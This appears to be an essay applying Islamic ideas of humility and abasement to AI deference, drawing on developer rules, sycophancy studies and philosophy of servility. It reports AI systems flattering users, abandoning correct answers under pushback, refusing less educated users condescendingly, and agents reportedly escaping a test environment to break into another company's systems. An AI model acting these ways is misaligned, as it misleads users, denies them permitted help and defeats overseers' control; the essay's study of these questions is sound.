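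Muslim ethicists who write about AI have mostly discussed the people who build and use it. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on fiqh, Islamic jurisprudence, to guide AI's development and use. *Conscience after Code* comes closer to the idea of servanthood, since its main argument is that technology must remain an assistant to human conscience and cannot inherit moral authority. It relies partly on muḥāsaba, the practice of self-examination that gave al-Muḥāsibī his name. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, wants Muslims to think less about how AI challenges the mind and more about the heart, which Islam regards as a moral and spiritual centre as well as a seat of emotion. No Muslim ethicist seems to have used the distinction between humility and abasement to judge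 how an AI system behaves, so applying the old tests to one goes beyond what anyone in the tradition has argued.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives the most detailed description of the attitude it wants behind the deference. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character the company tries to train into the model. Anthropic wants Claude to be very helpful, but from "self-assured generosity" and not "anxious servility", and does not want it to value obedience for its own sake. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or tell white lies. It may set limits with abusive users, and its sense of security should not depend on approval.

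Claude must also not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or stop it. It may disagree with its overseers, object, and refuse to take part in something it judges seriously wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to get its way. Fortune (2026) highlighted the section in which Anthropic admits that it does not know whether Claude has any consciousness or moral status. The company says it cares about Claude's well-being partly for Claude's own sake and partly because Claude's well-being may affect its judgement.

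OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats flattery mainly as a failure of honesty. In the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer should not change with the wording of the question. When a user asks for criticism of his work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board". OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the new version clarifies how to handle false premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which guards against the opposite fault of claiming too much.

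Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Its core philosophy is that people matter more than AI, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). *Microsoft решила, что ИИ не личность. Новые модели обучат подчиняться человеку* ("Microsoft Has Decided That AI Is Not a Person. New Models Will Learn to Obey Humans"; Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. Microsoft rejects legal personality and rights for AI, and even AI welfare, and it does not want its models to act as if they had feelings or wishes of their own. Under the draft, the models must follow the code first, then the organisation that uses them, then the individual user. They must pause, undo or abandon a task when a person tells them to, and may not start again without permission. Microsoft has not trained any model on the draft, and it plans to use a revised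 version for models from 2027 onwards.

AI models do not always follow their makers' written rules. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it praised users so lavishly. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such rules, cites the episode as an example of a model breaking them.

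### An apology

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when al-Ghazālī died, and it answers 1101. The user corrects it, and it replies, "You're right, I'm sorry. He died in 1111." This reply easily passes the classical tests. The correction was true, the user was entitled to a correct date, and the chatbot would presumably have replied the same way to a schoolchild as to a professor.

The chatbot could also apologise badly. An apology would be false if the date it first gave was right. Following a correction with a paragraph about how unforgivable the error was would be something like straightening the cobbler's sandals, which al-Ghazālī thought more than the occasion called for. Askell and colleagues similarly write that Claude should own its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation.

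Even the short apology is awkward if "sorry" reports a feeling. Al-Fuḍayl disliked seeing more humility in a man's appearance than in his heart, and a system with no inner life would show more humility than it has every time it apologised. Microsoft's rule against pretending to have feelings seems to count against the apology too. But most people use "sorry" as a polite formula, much as most people at court used the caliph's title. A chatbot can avoid the problem by answering "That was wrong, he died in 1111", which gives the user everything he is owed.

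### Dropping a correct answer

Now suppose the chatbot gives the right date, the user says "No, it was 1101", and the chatbot thanks him and agrees. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured how often this happens in SycEval (2025). They put questions in mathematics and medicine to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The models changed their answers to suit the rebuttal in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the rates are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

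Fanous and colleagues call both kinds of change sycophantic. Al-Fuḍayl, who defined humility as accepting the truth from whoever speaks it, would want to look more closely at the changes for the better, since a student who gives up a wrong answer when someone shows him the right one is behaving well. But a model that agrees with everybody will also move from wrong to right whenever the user is right, so the improvement alone does not prove that the model was responding to the truth. One would have to test whether it changes its answer when given good reasons and keeps it when given bad ones.

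Abasement is harder to measure in a model than it sounds. Rebuttals that cited sources for the wrong answer led models into error most often, but a model that believes a bogus citation has misjudged the evidence, which is a different fault from giving way because someone is displeased. Similarly, a judge who believes a forged document may be careless, but he has not abased himself before the forger. Bare contradiction is a better test of whether a model gives way to displeasure, because it offers the model nothing except the user's disagreement.

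Al-Ghazālī's humble man gives up part of what is due to him, such as a good seat at a gathering. The chatbot gave up the correct date of al-Ghazālī's death, which was not its to give up. The user asked for the date and is now misinformed, whether or not the chatbot had any dignity to lose. The requirement to be truthful is enough to identify the fault in this case, and the word "abasement" adds very little.

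### An important user

A user tells a chatbot that he runs a large investment fund and pastes in a weak business plan. The chatbot calls the plan visionary. When a student sends the same plan, the chatbot points out that the costs exceed the income.

Al-Muḥāsibī suggested checking whether people show more humility before the rich than the poor, and ʿAbdallāh al-Rāzī defined humility as making no distinctions in service. This is difficult to check in people, because a scholar who had received a visitor as a governor would remember him when he returned as a cobbler. A developer can largely avoid this problem with a chatbot by sending the plan in two fresh conversations and changing only the sentence about the sender. Al-Ghazālī's test for presents, which involves imagining the recipient without his office, also becomes an experiment that someone can run in an afternoon.

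In a related experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added short invented biographies of the user to factual questions (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024). Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending. Al-Rāzī's definition rules out this contempt for the lowly as well as flattery of the great.

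Some differences in treatment are reasonable. A surgeon and a ten-year-old who ask about appendicitis should get different answers. Anthropic also lets a business that builds a product on Claude give it instructions that an ordinary user cannot override. Al-Ghazālī similarly let custom determine who receives which courtesies. A customer's position may determine whose instructions take priority, but it has no bearing on whether his business plan is sound.

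Checking whether a system treats everyone equally will not catch one that flatters everybody. In Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

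A flattering chatbot seems to encourage, a little, both parts of pride: scorn for the truth and contempt for people. Muslim moralists usually worried about what flattery did to the flatterer. With a chatbot, the harm falls on the person flattered and on anyone he has quarrelled with, who wasn't part of the conversation and is now less likely to get an apology.

But agreeing with someone is often harmless. Big Medium's *What are the “values” of AI?* quotes Anthropic researchers who found that Claude mirrored users' values about 28% of the time. They thought this was sometimes appropriate and sometimes sycophantic. Counting how often a system agrees cannot separate the two, just as an onlooker could not tell the scholar's two bows apart.

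### Correction from an overseer

An engineer whose job is to supervise an AI system tells it to stop halfway through a task, and it stops. This looks the most submissive of the four cases, but it is better than the flattery because the system asserts nothing false and gains nothing by stopping, and the engineer is entitled to give the order. Her authority matters here in a way that a user's wealth does not. Antipov reports that in July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, treated the incident as a warning for the whole industry.

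The hadith about the commander who ordered his soldiers into a fire is a better guide to AI deference than the story of Iblīs. A system that refuses correction because it trusts its own judgement resembles Iblīs, but the command he refused came from God, and an AI system's overseers are fallible. The soldiers could refuse to walk into the fire without attacking their commander or deserting. Anthropic draws much the same line when it permits Claude to decline to take part in something seriously wrong but not to resist being stopped. An order to stop is usually safer to obey than an order to act, though there are exceptions, such as when a system is halfway through sending a flood warning.

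An overseer's authority over what a system does also need not extend to the facts. If the engineer insists that al-Ghazālī died in 1101, the system should still answer 1111. Askell and colleagues write that the safety they want does not require Claude to defer to anyone about what is true or good.

Al-ʿAskarī's test, whether the person who bows could have resisted, is more troublesome. If Microsoft's training works as planned, its models will reliably comply when someone corrects them, and it may make little sense to say they could have resisted. By that test, their compliance would be tadhallul, self-abasement. Yet it seems wrong to call it degrading, just as it would be wrong to say a camel degrades itself by kneeling.

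Arabic describes a tame camel as dhalūl rather than dhalīl (abject). If an AI system is a tool, then a correctable one is also dhalūl, and this is a compliment. But the word covers only part of what such systems do, because they also give advice and can flatter a user, for example by calling a business plan visionary.

### Whose greed is it?

Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh taught that abasement grows only from greed. On this view, a system that wants nothing could not abase itself, even if it constantly flattered users. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether any current AI system wants things in the sense he meant.

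The history of GPT-4o suggests that something like greed may come in through training. *SpecEval* connects the model's sycophancy with a reward based on user feedback. During training, developers adjust a model to produce more of whatever scores highly, so if users' approval raises the score, the model becomes better at winning approval. The result can look like ambition, but the finished chatbot need not be hoping for a reward in any particular conversation.

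The company certainly wants customers to come back, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. A company that knows this and leaves the flattery in resembles a merchant who sends a smooth-tongued servant to court. The servant may expect nothing from the ruler, since any favour will go to his master. The Muslim moralists wrote about flatterers who abased themselves for their own gain. With AI, the company can have the motive while the chatbot does the flattering, and the motive test then applies to the company's decisions about training rather than to the chatbot's sentences.

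This makes the test easier to apply in one way, because a company leaves records of what it rewarded, what its own tests found before release and what it did afterwards. Greed in the heart is harder to see, and al-Muḥāsibī had to send people to carry firewood to detect it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update counts in its favour, although the company may have acted partly because public complaints had made the update embarrassing.

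### A servant of whom?

The word tawāḍuʿ implies that someone has a rank and gives up part of it. A chatbot has no rank to give up. Neither does a cook who has no seat at a gathering, but she has a dignity that comes from being God's servant.

The servanthood that protects people from abasement involves a heart that can know God and turn away from Him, and no one has given a good reason to think that a language model has one. A Muslim could say that machines belong to God too, since the Qurʾan describes the sun, the moon, the mountains and the trees as bowing down to Him (Q 22:18). But a household appliance would belong to God in the same sense, and this gives it no reason to resist abasement.

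No AI system chose to be deferential, and in the Qurʾan, enforced lowness earns no credit. Human beings do not choose their upbringing either, but al-Ghazālī expected adults to examine the habits it had left them with and retrain them if necessary. A chatbot can criticise its own habits fluently when asked, but changing them is mostly up to the developer.

### Hill on servility

Thomas Hill's essay Servility and Self-Respect (1973) explains the vice without appealing to God or social rank. One of his examples is a wife wholly devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he prefers and moves house when he wants to. She tends not to form interests of her own, and counts any she does form as less important than his. She agrees that women are as able as men. She is happy because she believes that a wife's proper role is to serve and that she does it well.

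Hill thinks a person can give up a great deal to serve someone else without being servile, if she understands that she has a right to refuse and gives that right its proper weight. Servile people either fail to understand their moral rights or do not care enough about them. This account covers the retired clerk who defers to strangers from habit, a case that Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's theory of greed could not easily explain.

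On Hill's account, grovelling does not make a system servile. A system would be servile if it had moral rights and sincerely dismissed them, so whether an AI system can have the vice depends on what it is owed. The developers disagree about that. Microsoft denies that its models have rights or welfare. If Microsoft is right, a model that denies them too is being accurate. If not, Microsoft would be training its models to have the defect that Hill found in the wife. Anthropic runs the opposite risk, since a chatbot trained to behave as if it had a self worth respecting may persuade users of something false. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to confidently claim or deny that they are conscious. That seems the most defensible policy while nobody knows whether they are, although it leaves open how people should treat the models in the meantime.

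### Designing willing servants

In The Ethics of Robot Servitude (2007) and Designing People to Serve (2011), Steve Petersen defends designing future systems to love serving people, even if those systems have moral rights. He imagines an artificial person who truly enjoys doing laundry. Nobody forces this person to work against its will, and nobody has taken another life away from it, because it did not exist and had no other plans before its makers designed it. Humans also get their basic desires from evolution and upbringing, and a man who enjoys good food or his children's company is no less free because he never chose to enjoy them. If the artificial person most wants to do this work, Petersen sees no wrong in having made it that way.

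Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take the opposing view in "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). One of their examples is a conscious space probe designed to want to dive into the Sun, where it will gladly die for some scientific data. They argue that a system which deserves the same moral consideration as a human being should properly appreciate its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. The probe's joy does not excuse its makers, because they have made a being that throws away its life and cannot see that its life is precious.

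Petersen could concede that it is wrong to build a probe that willingly dies for a small result, and still defend building a robot that enjoys doing laundry. Someone who dies for so little undervalues his own life, but a person can enjoy ironing without doing so. A nurse may love looking after people and still refuse to let a patient hit her, and a designer could presumably build a laundry robot with the same self-respect.

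The demand for freedom is harder for Petersen to meet. Designers who are paid for reliable service have a strong incentive to make all other ways of life unappealing to the servant. Parents also shape their children's desires, but clumsily, and most children resist. Petersen can answer that every desire comes from somewhere, and that building restlessness into the servant is not obviously kind. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the servant to be discontented, but Schwitzgebel and Garza ask only that it be able to consider something else. If it learned about other lives, had time to think and still preferred the laundry, that would be some evidence of what al-ʿAskarī called humility, because it could have done otherwise. Its contentment would not be evidence of humility if its makers had ensured that the question could never occur to it.

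The freedom Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for conflicts with what developers now want, because a system free to explore other values may settle on some that its overseers think dangerous and want to correct. As long as nobody can reliably check a system's values, this risk is a good reason to keep the power to correct it. It is also a good reason to follow another of their recommendations, to avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. Anthropic builds Claude even though it admits that it does not know Claude's moral status.

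Islamic theology could hardly object to designed servants as such, since God declares in the Qurʾan that He created human beings only to worship Him (Q 51:56). A Muslim would more naturally object to the designer. Al-Ghazālī likened a proud man to a slave wearing the king's crown. Someone who made a conscious being to adore and obey him would go further than Pharaoh, who did not create his subjects. It is harder to condemn Petersen's customer, who only wants clean shirts.
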